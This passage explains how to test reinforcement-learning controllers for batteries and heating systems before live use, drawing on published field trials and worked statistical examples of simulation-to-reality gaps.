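Firms that manage battery trading have little reason to publish their losses. ESS News' *Digging into how BESS assets actually trade* describes optimising battery revenues as one of the most competitive businesses in the sector. A firm that reported a loss could lose customers, and a detailed explanation could reveal its strategy to rivals. This is an inference from the firms' incentives, since firms that don't disclose losses don't explain why.

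Some owners may also lack the data to tell whether the policy, a weak battery or the market caused a bad month. ESS News cites a survey of 117 battery operators by the analytics firm Twaice, in which many reported difficulty getting performance data and inconsistent reports from suppliers. However, lenders ask for performance histories they can audit, so better records probably exist in private.

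Selective publication would make the public record too favourable. Suppose 20 firms test learned policies that are no better than their old rules, and the measured yearly advantage varies by chance with a standard deviation of €20,000. About ten firms will measure a gain. If only those ten publish, the record will contain ten successes, with an average gain of about €16,000, and no failures.

Published results can also be biased against learned policies, because a firm with a profitable policy has a reason to hide it. Each rival that copies the policy reduces the price difference it exploits. The small number of published live results is therefore not evidence that learned policies fail. A battery owner who wants to know how well a trading firm's policies perform can ask for the results of every battery the firm managed over a fixed period, including those whose owners have since left.

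## Field trials in buildings and factories

Live results are easier to find for heating and cooling than for electricity trading, because research groups run many of the heating and cooling trials and some groups publish disappointing results. For example, a learned policy for a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt performed better than the existing rules in simulation but worse in the plant.

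### The Darmstadt heating network

Lademann and colleagues analyse a trial in the hottest of the factory's three thermal networks, which supplies production processes and heats the building. Two gas-fired combined heat and power units and a condensing boiler provide the heat. A controller can charge and discharge one insulated tank, the active storage, but cannot directly operate the second, the buffer, which sits between the producers and consumers of heat. The weather hardly affects this network, so the researchers could repeat experiments under similar conditions, which is seldom possible in a field trial.

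The controller has to keep the water at the top of the buffer at 70°C during production, or at 55°C when the network only heats the building, and it should also keep costs low. The electricity from the combined units either replaces purchases or earns a feed-in payment, so the best time to run them depends on the electricity price. Because the active storage can hold the heat until someone needs it, the controller can run the units when the price is favorable, as with the grid battery in the running example.

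Every three minutes, the policy turns each combined unit and the boiler off or runs them at one of two temperature settings, and it charges, discharges or idles the active storage. Four components with three options each give $3^4 = 81$ possible actions. The researchers derived these options from the old rules and gave up continuous settings to make the plant run more stably. They also blocked any action that would stop a combined unit less than three hours after it started.

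The policy replaced only the top layer of control, so the plant's own controller still operated the pumps and valves in the right order. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer went outside 45 to 85°C during production, or 40 to 85°C in building mode, the old rules took over until it returned to that range. The trial continued during these interventions, so the results reflect the combined performance of the policy and its fallback controller.

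The policy trained in a simulator written in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. The researchers calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant, and over a two-day check its total electricity use was off by 6% and its total gas use by 5%. Lademann, Clement and colleagues report in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that in an earlier 24-hour check, the simulated plant used 13.3% too little electricity and 11.6% too little gas.

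Total energy is a lenient test of such a model, because an overestimate in the morning can cancel an underestimate in the afternoon, and the total can be right even when the simulated tank temperatures are wrong. Several parameters also ended up at the edge of their allowed range after calibration, which Lademann and colleagues take as evidence of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

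### From 90 simulated days to three real ones

The table compares the policy with the old rules. The temperature shortfall is how far the water at the top of the buffer fell below its target, and the running time is how long a combined unit ran on average between starting and stopping.

| | Rules, simulator | Policy, simulator | Rules, plant | Policy, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
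| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The policy was 1.6 ct/kWh cheaper than the rules in the simulator but 0.3 ct/kWh more expensive in the plant. Of this 1.9 ct/kWh shift, 1.4 came from a rise in the policy's cost and 0.5 from a fall in the rules' cost. The policy's energy efficiency was about the same in both settings, while the rules' efficiency was five percentage points higher in the plant.

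The simulation may have underestimated how well the rules perform, or conditions during the three days in the plant may have favored them. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because the 90 simulated days and the three real ones cover different conditions. Simulating the same three days from the same starting temperatures would show how much of the change in cost came from errors in the model.

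The temperature shortfall is clearer evidence of a problem with the policy. The rules had a shortfall of 1.1 K in both settings, whereas the policy's rose from 0.9 to 3.5 K. This larger shortfall was the main reason the policy's total reward in the plant was −297, compared with −95 for the rules. The fallback controller did not prevent the shortfall because it allows a much wider range of temperatures in the middle of the tank. Water at 66°C is too cold for a process that needs 70°C, but the rules take over only at 45°C.

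Lademann and colleagues attribute the loss to the simulated dynamics, which did not match the plant closely enough despite the calibration. They don't trace it to a particular component. One possible source is the heat stored in the tanks, which they say is hard to determine because hot water settles above cold and each tank has only three temperature sensors. For example, if the sensors sat at one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths of a tank's height and read 45, 70 and 70°C from bottom to top, the boundary between cold and hot water would lie somewhere between the lower two sensors, so hot water could fill anything from half to five-sixths of the tank. A policy trained on simulated tanks may misestimate the heat in a real tank that mixes differently.

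The policy also depended heavily on the storage. It kept the active storage on permanently, often switched between charging and discharging, and never used the second combined unit. The rules ran the plant very differently. The earlier model check had used data from conventional control, so it could have missed errors that mattered only under the policy's unusual operation. This would fit the argument in the background section that a model tends to be most accurate in situations that occur under the old controller.

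### Unequal starting temperatures

The researchers controlled the heat demand, the factory's electricity demand and the operating mode in the real trials, but they could not give both controllers the same starting temperatures. This matters in a short trial. If a 20 m³ tank starts 15 K warmer for one controller, it holds about 350 kWh of extra heat. That is almost 5% of the 7,200 kWh that a network averaging 100 kW delivers in three days. The difference in operating cost between the policy and the rules was less than 4%.

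Lademann and colleagues report cost per kWh, which makes trials with different lengths and starting states easier to compare. But dividing by energy does not remove the benefit of starting with a warm tank unless the calculation also corrects for the change in stored heat. A cold start could also increase the average temperature shortfall. If a buffer started 30 K below target and took six hours to warm up evenly, the warm-up alone would add 1.25 K to the three-day average, about half the difference between the policy and the rules.

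The trial also contains few independent events. Runs lasted 10.8 hours on average, so a single combined unit could complete at most six in 72 hours, and one run that ended early for an unrelated reason would noticeably change the average. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that the simulated savings carried over in full, but too weak to establish that the policy costs 0.3 ct/kWh more in the long run.

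### A policy that ignored the electricity price

Some of the policy's weaknesses were already present in the simulator, where it made no use of volatile electricity prices even though it observed the current price and had a tank to store heat. Its simulated saving of 1.6 ct/kWh came from other changes in operation. The constant use of storage made the network react more slowly to disturbances, which helped keep it stable.

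Lademann and colleagues suggest three connected reasons. The policy had no forecasts, so it could not predict whether the price would rise later in the day. The penalties for low temperatures and frequent switching may have outweighed the delayed savings on electricity. The discount factor may also have given future savings too little weight.

The discount factor has a large effect when decisions are only three minutes apart. A price peak 12 hours ahead is 240 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a euro saved at that peak counts as 9 cents now, whereas with 0.999 it counts as 79 cents. The researchers tuned the discount factor along with the algorithm's other settings and compared the results without discounting, but none of the resulting policies followed prices.

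Comparing the learned policy with model predictive control (MPC) could help to locate the fault. If MPC did well in the simulator but also lost its advantage in the plant, the model would be the more likely cause. If MPC kept its advantage, the policy would be more suspect, although the two controllers may use different models. The Darmstadt group has run this experiment, and *Supplementary Material* (2026), the dataset for its companion benchmark, contains simulated and real results for reinforcement learning, MPC and a market-based controller in the same heating network. The published comparison by Lademann and colleagues covers only the learned policy and the rules, so it does not show whether MPC transferred better.

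### A month in an Indiana house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, where each was tested for about a month. The 208 m² house dates from the 1920s and has a heat pump and an electric backup heater, which uses much more electricity than the heat pump to produce the same heat.

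The learned controller did not train in a simulator. It started from a month of data recorded under the existing controller and learned to imitate that controller, while fitting a simple model of the house. It then updated the model and its own priorities every night during the trial. In the model, the indoor temperature $T$ changes over a short time $\Delta t$ by roughly

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{\Delta t}{C}\left(Q + A\,S + \frac{T_{\text{mass}}-T}{R_1} + \frac{T_{\text{outside}}-T}{R_2}\right).$$

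$C$ is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, and $Q$ is the heat from the heat pump and the backup heater. $S$ is the strength of the sunlight, and $A$ describes how much of it warms the house. $T_{\text{mass}}$ is the temperature of the house's heavy materials, and $T_{\text{outside}}$ is the outdoor temperature. The resistances $R_1$ and $R_2$ determine how slowly heat flows between the indoor air and the heavy materials or the outdoors. MPC used a similar model, but engineers fitted it in several steps and trained a separate program to estimate heat from the sun, people and appliances.

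This trial measures the advantage over the existing controller, which depends on how one accounts for comfort. It cannot measure the drop from simulation to reality because there is no simulator score for comparison.

| | Existing controller | Learned controller | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saving | | 22% | 20% |
| Energy saving adjusted for indoor temperature | | 7.3% | 12.7% |
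| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.6% | 14.1% | 9.3% |

The first saving allows only for the weather. Mulayim and colleagues fitted a curve of each controller's daily electricity use against the outdoor temperature and compared the curves between −7 and 5°C. For the adjusted figures, they replaced the outdoor temperature with the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, because a controller can save energy simply by letting the house get colder. If it is 0°C outside, turning the thermostat down from 21 to 19°C cuts heat loss by almost 10% without a better controller.

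The existing controller held the house at a constant 21°C, whereas the other two followed a schedule of 20°C by day and 18°C at night. An ordinary programmable thermostat with the same schedule would have achieved part of both savings. The learned controller also chose 19°C instead of 20°C on a cold day. After adjustment for the cooler rooms, the 95% interval for its saving runs from −1% to about 15%, so it may have saved nothing more than the lower temperatures explain.

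The difference in comfort is partly due to how the two controllers weighted discomfort. MPC recalculated its weight every 12 hours to keep the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%, while the learned controller used a fixed weight. The learned controller's predicted share fell from 14.1% to 10.1% when the researchers calculated it from the thermostat's sensor instead of the one in the air duct. The occupants complained three times in the month, twice when the house was at the 18°C they had asked for.

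The tests also took place in different winters. The existing controller and MPC ran between December 2022 and April 2023, and the learned controller ran in January and February 2025. The curves correct for outdoor temperature, but a change in the household's habits between those winters would appear as a difference between controllers.

The learned controller's main practical benefit was that it needed less engineering. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting it up in another house would take two days, compared with five for MPC. Sensors would add about four days in either case. The researchers consider both controllers too expensive for ordinary homes, because one engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, which equals several years of energy savings.

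### Thermostats, relays and open bathroom doors

A simulator usually carries out every action exactly as the policy chose it. In the Indiana house, neither advanced controller could set the heat pump's power. The program calculated a power level, predicted the indoor temperature an hour later, rounded that temperature to half a degree and sent it to the thermostat, which then controlled how long the heating ran.

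The controller and the thermostat also used different sensors. The controller used the temperature of the air returning through the duct, which represents the whole house fairly well, while the thermostat responded to the air around it and often switched the heating off early. Suppose the controller plans to use 3 kWh to warm the house from 19 to 20°C. After 40 minutes and 2 kWh, the thermostat's sensor reads 20°C and it switches the heating off, but the duct sensor reads only 19.6°C. If the program records the planned 3 kWh, it will underestimate how much each kWh warms the house.

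Failed commands corrupt the learning more severely. If a connection fault keeps a heating command from reaching the thermostat, the house cools, and the program records that it cooled after a command to heat. An update based on such data pushes the model in the wrong direction. A command from MPC would also have failed, but MPC's fixed model would not have changed. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat and learning only from commands that took effect.

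During the trial, the learned model's value for $A$ became negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. The mismatched sensors contributed noise, but the data also covered too narrow a range of operation to determine all the parameters at once. To learn how a house responds, engineers have to vary the heating more than usual, which makes it harder for the controller to imitate normal operation.

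External faults interrupted the learned controller five times and caused about seven days of downtime. The analysis excludes days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. This is reasonable for comparing control methods, but it means the savings figure leaves out some of the days when the technology failed, and an owner has to pay for the energy used on those days too.

Similar faults appeared in a trial in an occupied house in Madrid, this time with a policy trained in a simulator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) modelled the house in EnergyPlus and trained a policy to set the heat pump's water temperature and open or close the valves of each floor circuit. The policy then ran in the house without further learning. Five of the seven authors work for Georg Fischer, a building-technology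 company that is developing the controller as a product.

The policy kept the rooms within the desired temperatures with only a few exceptions. Most of these were in rooms that the spring sun overheated while the valves were already closed, so no heating controller could have prevented them. Before that, however, the researchers had to correct the simulator several times:

- The house had no sensors for diffuse sunlight or for the temperature of the water entering one side of the heat pump. The simulated policy had used both, so the researchers removed these inputs and trained again.
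- Outdoor humidity and sunlight differed substantially from the weather file in the simulator. Changing the simulated values improved the policy's performance in the house.
- Indoor humidity rose suddenly when people showered and left the bathroom door open. The researchers extended the building model so that moisture could spread to neighbouring rooms.

The third correction is relevant to heating because Manjavacas and colleagues found that relative humidity was among the inputs that most influenced the policy's decisions in the simulator, along with indoor temperature and the time. The simulator reproduced humidity badly, so a shower could have influenced the heating. Engineers can use this kind of analysis to decide which simulated inputs to check first, and it takes little effort compared with a field trial.

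The house also had a communication problem because its valves received commands through Wi-Fi relays in a metal cabinet, which weakened the signal. The policy acted every 30 minutes, so a relay that missed one command could leave a valve in the wrong position for half an hour, which was long enough to matter. The one or two minutes the valves took to move made little difference because the floor warmed over hours. Engineers who include faults in domain randomisation therefore need to give them realistic durations.

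People in the house also changed the thermostat, which the simulated occupants had not done. Underfloor heating reacts slowly, and occupants who noticed no immediate effect sometimes changed the setting again. This caused unnecessary heating and made it hard to tell which results came from the policy.

Manjavacas and colleagues ran no other controller in the house, so the trial could not measure savings. They argue that switching controllers every few days would have been unfair, because warmth stored in the heated floor under one controller would affect the results of the next. The trial therefore shows that a policy trained in a corrected simulator can keep a real house comfortable in spring, but not that it does so more cheaply than an ordinary heating curve.

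### Trials in which the policy kept its advantage

Several policies trained in simulators have beaten a baseline in real buildings. Mulayim and colleagues describe a 2022 trial by Svetozarevic and colleagues in Dübendorf, Switzerland, in which the policy adjusted the valve of a radiant floor in a residential unit of a demonstration building. It used 27% less energy than the baseline. In 2025, Montazeri and colleagues published results from a longer trial there, which used ceiling heating panels. Their policy used 26–32% less energy without reducing comfort.

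Both Swiss policies were trained in simulation, using neural networks that predict how rooms respond to heating. For the later trial, Montazeri and colleagues used a "physically consistent" network, which has constraints that rule out certain impossible predictions, such as a room getting colder when heating increases. The Indiana controller had no comparable constraint on its solar parameter, which allowed it to learn that sunshine cools a house.

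Kurte and colleagues (2020) tested a policy in a house with two air-conditioned zones in Knoxville, Tennessee. The policy, which was trained in a simple model of heat flow, switched between high and low thermostat settings and reportedly cut costs by 11–21%. Another policy was trained in a similarly simple model, which Silvestri and colleagues fitted to measurements from a building that heats and cools its rooms through pipes in the structure. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that this policy controlled temperatures 68% better than the best rule-based controller over two months of cooling, without using more energy.

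The table sets these trials beside the two in which simulator-trained policies failed to show a measured gain.

| Trial | Simulator used for training | Duration | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knoxville, air conditioning | Simple heat-flow model | 5 days | Simulated | 11–21% lower cost |
| Dübendorf, floor heating | Neural network | 5 days | Measured | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, ceiling panels | Neural network with physical constraints | 30 days | Measured | 26–32% less energy |
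| Silvestri and colleagues, cooling | Simple heat-flow model fitted to the building | 2 months | Best rule-based controller | 68% better temperature control |
| Madrid, floor heating | EnergyPlus | Late March to early April | None | Mostly within comfort limits |
| Darmstadt, factory heating | Calibrated Modelica model | 3 days | Rule-based controller | About 4% higher cost |

More detailed simulators did not reliably produce better results. The Darmstadt model included physical components and control logic, yet the policy trained in it performed worse than rule-based control, while two policies trained in much simpler models performed well. The tasks differ too much to conclude that simple models are better. A concrete floor or ceiling smooths out the effects of brief control errors, and people tolerate a range of room temperatures, whereas the Darmstadt policy had to coordinate four components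 and meet a fixed supply temperature. Similarly, in the grid models, wrong line values did little harm to policies that only had to keep voltages within a range.

The Silvestri trial also shows why the different measures of the gap should be reported separately. In simulation, the policy controlled temperature as well as an ideal MPC but used 29% more energy. It still beat the best available rules in the real building, so an owner who rejected it for falling short of an ideal controller would have given up an improvement.

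The percentages in the table are not comparable, partly because the baselines differ. The Knoxville saving uses a simulated baseline, so it is only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose running the house under the policy costs $8.50 a day and the simulator calculates $10 for the old controller, a saving of 15%. If the old controller would have cost $9, the true saving is less than 6%.

A measured baseline avoids this problem, but a single building usually has to run the two controllers at different times, when the weather can differ. If the house is kept at 20°C and the outdoor temperature averages 2°C during the baseline and 5°C during the policy's run, the milder weather alone cuts heat loss by 17%. Researchers can correct for this with curves like those in the Indiana trial, but five days provide few points to fit one.

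A wasteful baseline can also make any new controller look good. Mulayim and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Wang and Dong in a commercial testbed, in which reinforcement learning saved 48% of energy and a form of MPC based on measured data saved more than 50%. Because the savings were so similar, most of them probably came from replacing the baseline rather than from the choice of method. Wang and Dong also found that failures often came from communication errors, as in Indiana and Madrid, and less from the control algorithms. MPC needed more computing during operation, while reinforcement learning needed more training time beforehand.

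### Forty-three days of residential tests

Mulayim and colleagues knew of only four earlier peer-reviewed field experiments with reinforcement learning in residential buildings, with a combined length of 43 days. The shortest was a three-day test in Leuven, Belgium, in 2016, of an air-conditioning controller that learned to run when solar panels were producing power. The controller was trained in the test room over 15 days, without a simulator. The Knoxville trial and the first Swiss trial lasted five days each, and the second Swiss trial lasted 30.

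The evidence on residential policies trained in simulators is therefore even narrower than the total suggests. It covers 40 days, 35 of them in Dübendorf. Before the second Swiss trial, it covered only ten days in two places. A reported saving of about 30% at Dübendorf is good evidence that transfer can work, but weak evidence of how a policy would perform in an old house with a different heating system and occupants who override the controls.

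Many more tests have taken place in commercial buildings, according to the same review, but Lademann and colleagues find very few studies that put reinforcement learning into a real industrial energy system. The main earlier example they describe, by Ranzau (2025), took place in the same Darmstadt factory. They expect further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in a working factory, where an experiment can interrupt production.

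The few trials also cover little of the year. The Madrid trial missed the coldest months, and the Silvestri trial covered one cooling season. Industrial plants change over longer periods as equipment loses efficiency, owners add components and electricity contracts change. Lademann and colleagues warn that each such change may require engineers to update the simulator and retrain the policy, so a successful trial is evidence about the plant and the policy as they were at the time.

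## Combining the tests before a policy goes live

An owner can run the inexpensive tests first and then replace the simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time. The early tests can reveal simple mistakes, such as an incorrectly entered battery efficiency, before a live trial, where finding them takes longer and costs more.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks | Wrong efficiency, power limits or heat storage | Errors in conditions nobody measured |
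| Altered simulators | Dependence on one exact value | Errors that every version shares |
| Backtest | Weak results on later prices, trading costs, wear | Price impact, unfilled orders, equipment faults |
| Reacting market | Losses from price impact and from rivals with the same strategy | The behaviour of real rivals |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, lost commands, unsafe restarts | Errors in the parts that are still simulated |
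| Shadow operation | Late, missing or mislabelled live data | Price impact, unfilled orders, the plant's response |
| Small live trial | Rejected offers, settlement errors, equipment faults | Small gains, rare events, price impact at full size |
| Monitored use | Ageing, market changes, rare events | Problems that have not yet cost anything |

Each step needs a stop rule, a condition set in advance under which the owner halts and goes back. Without one, the owner is tempted to explain away a bad result after months of work.

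Suppose the owner of the running example's 10 MWh battery has trained a policy to replace a timing rule. All the results for this battery are invented. The rule earns an average of €400 a day, and the policy has to earn at least €20 a day more (5%) to cover its upkeep.

### Four tests at a desk

The first four tests need a computer, market records and some measurements from the battery.

| Test | Stop if | Result | Owner's response |
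|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks | Measured efficiency is more than one percentage point from the model's | 93% each way instead of 95% | Corrects the model and retrains |
| Altered simulators | The policy earns less than the rule in any plausible version | €10 a day less if the charge sensor reads 5% too high | Trains with biased sensors; the worst case is now €6 more |
| Backtest | The lead over the rule is below €20, or MPC earns more | €34 more than the rule, €12 more than MPC | Continues |
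| Reacting market | The lead is below €20 when five other batteries use the same policy | €22 with five, €9 with ten | Continues, but counts new batteries |

A retrained policy is a new policy, so the owner has to repeat the earlier tests after each correction. An owner who retrains until a version passes on the test year has to run the final backtest on a period not yet used.

It would be convenient to have a single number for how far a simulator is from reality. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate one from data. Their method trains neural networks to translate observations from the simulator and from the real system into a shared set of coordinates, called a latent space, in which one model predicts what happens next in both. Let $p(o)$ be the coordinates of a real observation $o$. A further network, $m$,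 converts them into the coordinates that the same observation would have if it came from the simulator. If the two systems behave alike, $m$ has nothing to change. The estimated gap is the average change over $N$ recorded observations:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\lVert m(p(o)) - p(o)\rVert.$$

Lin and Sun tested this on a simulated running robot. They treated the standard version as the real system and versions with stronger gravity or longer body parts as faulty simulators. In a separate experiment, they trained a policy in the standard version and measured how much of its score it lost in the changed ones.

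| Changed property | Estimated gap, 5% change | 10% change | 50% change | 100% change | Score lost, 50% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 20.7 | 59% |
| Torso length | 3.1 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 30.8 | 50% |
| Thigh length | 13.4 | 0.8 | 247.8 | 385.0 | 32% |

The estimate generally rises as a given error grows, but it ranks different errors badly. Among parameters changed by 50%, thigh length has by far the largest estimated gap but the smallest loss of score. The estimates also depended on which recorded data the researchers used. A battery owner could perhaps use such an estimate to notice that a simulator is becoming less accurate, but not to decide whether a wrong efficiency value matters more than a biased sensor. The owner can make that comparison in euros by running the policy in altered simulators.

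### Estimating a policy's results from old records

The battery's owner can backtest the policy because the battery barely affects prices. But in a heating plant, the recorded temperatures depend on what the old controller did. Off-policy evaluation uses records from another controller to estimate how a new policy would have performed.

The standard method, importance weighting, gives a recorded run more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. With $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each,

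$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right) G_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that the old controller chose each action, $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose it, and $G_i$ is the total reward of run $i$. The formula needs no model of the plant because the probability that a given action cools the building by one degree, for example, is the same under both controllers and cancels out of the ratio.

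Suppose an old controller decides at random whether to preheat a building at 5 am and does so on 20% of mornings. A morning costs €30 with preheating and €50 without. A new policy would preheat on 60% of mornings. Each preheated morning in the record gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each of the others gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Over 100 mornings, the estimated average cost is

$$\frac{20\times 3\times 30 + 80\times 0.5\times 50}{100} = €38,$$

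which is what the new policy would really cost.

Now suppose the old controller never preheats. The probability $\mu$ of preheating is then zero, so the record contains no preheated mornings. Every recorded morning gets a weight of 0.4, and the formula returns €20, which is less than any morning can cost. Weighting cannot correct this estimate because the record has no information about what preheating costs. This is a serious limitation in practice because thermostats, timetables and most MPC controllers are deterministic, meaning that they always choose the same action in the same situation.

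Engineers can prepare for off-policy evaluation by adding small random variations to the old controller and recording their probabilities. For example, the plant could preheat on a random 10% of mornings for a winter. Even then, the method works badly for long sequences of decisions. If the old controller had a 90% chance of taking the new policy's preferred action in each of a day's 96 quarter-hours, it would match the new policy for a whole day only about once in 25,000 days. The estimate would be zero for decades and then become enormous when a matching day occurred, because that day would get a weight of about 25,000.

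Another approach is to fit a model to the records and use it to predict the results of untried actions. The model always produces a prediction, but for actions the old controller never took, that prediction comes from the model's assumptions. *Prospects for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Avery and Young, 2023), a guide for energy companies, describes the same trade-off in training, where using historical records reduces the safety risk but often limits how much a policy can learn.

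### Hardware-in-the-loop

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. For the battery, the real equipment could be the computer that runs the policy, the communication network and the control unit of the inverter, which converts between the battery's direct current and the grid's alternating current. The simulator replaces the battery cells, the grid and the market. It sends voltages and charge levels to the control unit in the format the real battery uses, receives the unit's commands and calculates their effects before the next time step. In a larger version, the inverter is also real, and a controllable power source replaces the cells.

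An ordinary training simulator pauses until the policy has chosen an action, so its results leave out the effect of delays. If the 5 MW battery starts discharging 30 seconds late, it delivers 0.042 MWh less than its owner sold for that quarter-hour. At an imbalance price of €300 per MWh, the delay costs €12.50.

The test also lets engineers cause faults on purpose, whereas a live trial might run for months before the network failed at the evening peak. The battery's owner requires power to fall to zero within one minute of any fault. When the engineers unplug the network cable, the inverter keeps following its last command for ten minutes, which at full power amounts to 0.83 MWh and could cost €250. They change the inverter's settings and repeat the test.

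The test result is only as accurate as the simulated parts. If the simulated cells can accept full power when cold but the real cells can't, the policy will pass the test and then miss its schedule in winter.

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a benchmark that introduces real components in stages. The policy plays the video game Breakout, so nothing dangerous can happen, and the equipment costs less than $400 apart from the computers. There are three versions:

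1. In the simulation, the policy receives the game's image directly, and the game waits for each action.
2. In the version with real inputs, a camera films the screen, but the game still waits.
3. In the full real system, a second computer runs the game without waiting. The policy watches through the camera and acts through a device that imitates a keyboard and holds each key for 116 milliseconds.

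The table gives scores on a scale where random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

| | Simulation | Real inputs | Full real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in the simulation | 11.6 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| Policy trained in the version it is tested in | 11.6 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The camera alone cut the simulation-trained policy's score by 99.8% from its level in the simulation, although the pictures were only slightly blurred, darkened, distorted and discoloured, and a person could still play from them. Zhou and colleagues report the loss as 1160% because they measure it in units of human performance.

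The real keyboard and clock did not reduce the score further, but the policy was already playing at random, so this does not show that delays are harmless. Comparing the policies trained with real components is more informative. The policy trained with both the camera and real timing scored about a quarter less than the one trained with the camera alone. With only one training run per version, part of that difference may be chance.

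The size of this gap is mostly irrelevant to a battery policy, which takes a few dozen numbers as input instead of a picture. The staged design still applies, and engineers can improve it by testing real inputs and real commands separately, so that a failure in one test cannot hide a failure in the other. In the first test, the policy receives live sensor data and the simulator carries out its commands perfectly. In the second, the policy receives perfect data and the real control unit carries out its commands.

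Ten million training steps took 0.3 days in the simulation and 19.1 days in the full real system.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the policy runs on live data and a program records what it would have done, while the old controller makes the actual decisions. This is the first step in which the policy has to handle data as they arrive, when a price feed can stop for an hour, a forecast can come late, or a supplier can switch from kilowatts to megawatts without notice.

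Engineers can expose these faults by rerunning the policy a week later on archived data from the same period and comparing its decisions with those it made on live data. If the policy is deterministic, any difference means that the archive does not match what the policy received live, so a backtest on that archive would also be wrong.

The battery's owner runs the policy in this way for 28 days. The stop rule requires inputs to arrive complete and on time in 99% of the 2,688 quarter-hours, and the policy to make the same decisions when rerun on the archived data. The policy fails because on six days the weather forecast arrived after the deadline for day-ahead bids, although the archive gives it an earlier time. The owner switches to an older forecast, retrains the policy and repeats the backtest. The policy's lead over the rule-based controller falls from €34 to €29 a day.

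Shadow operation cannot show price impact because the policy's orders never reach the market. The large battery in the theory section, which trades 50 MWh, would record a profit of €3,000 a day in shadow operation but lose €2,000 a day once it started trading. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether anyone would have accepted the orders or how rivals would have responded.

Stored energy causes a further difficulty, because a policy that receives the real battery's charge has to act in situations that the old controller created. If the timing rule has already filled the battery by 3 am, for instance, the policy can't buy at 4 am and appears never to trade at that hour. A second version of the test, which takes little effort to run alongside the first, gives the policy an imaginary battery whose charge follows its own decisions. This produces a coherent record, but the charge again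 comes from the storage equation, so any error in that equation goes unnoticed.

### How long a live trial has to last

Lee and colleagues advise energy companies to start with pilot projects and to consider letting a person carry out or override the policy's recommendations. They also warn that a policy can occasionally behave in extreme ways that nobody predicted. A small trial limits the damage from such behaviour, but it must run for a surprisingly long time to show that a policy is slightly better than a rule.

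Suppose the owner compares the policy and the rule on the same days. The daily difference in profit, as a percentage of the rule's average, has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 30\%$, and the owner wants to detect an average gain of $\delta = 5\%$. These numbers are invented, too. The trial needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.8\times 30}{5}\right)^2 \approx 282$$

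independent days. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5%.

Solving for $\delta$ gives the smallest gain that a trial of a given length can reliably detect.

| Independent days | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 48% |
| 30 | 15% |
| 90 | 9% |
| 282 | 5% |

A three-day trial, like the one in Darmstadt, can therefore expose a large failure but can't reliably detect a difference of a few percent if daily results vary this much. The three-day figure in the table is also too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. An owner who has to estimate it from the same three days can reliably detect only gains of about 97% or more, twice the figure in the table.

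Neighbouring days are seldom independent, since a windy week can favour one controller every day. If the difference between the controllers on one day has a correlation of 0.3 with the difference on the day before, and this correlation shrinks by the same factor with each extra day between them, the trial needs $282 \times 1.3/0.7$, or about 524 days.

The best way to shorten a trial is to make the comparison less noisy. Halving the standard deviation to 15% cuts the required length from 282 days to 71. The battery's owner gives the policy a tenth of the battery (0.5 MW and 1 MWh) and lets the timing rule run the rest. Both trade at the same prices, and the software separately tracks the energy each has stored. In a heating plant, two controllers can't share a tank so easily and usually have to take turns, which brings back the problem of leftover heat.

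The owner should also decide in advance when to judge success. If the owner tests for a significant gain at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a test finds one, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 14%.

Some owners will not wait nine months in a changing market. They can rely on the backtest for evidence of a small gain, since it covers a full year and estimates this battery's lead with a standard error of about €6 a day. They can then use the live trial to look for large losses that the backtest could not include instead, and a few weeks may be enough for that.

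### Limits, a fallback and a gradual increase

The battery's owner puts the policy's limits in a separate program, so that a fault in the policy's software can't disable them. The program blocks any order above 0.5 MW, which would catch a unit error that turned 500 kW into 500 MW. It also blocks purchases above €300 per MWh and more than two full charging cycles a day.

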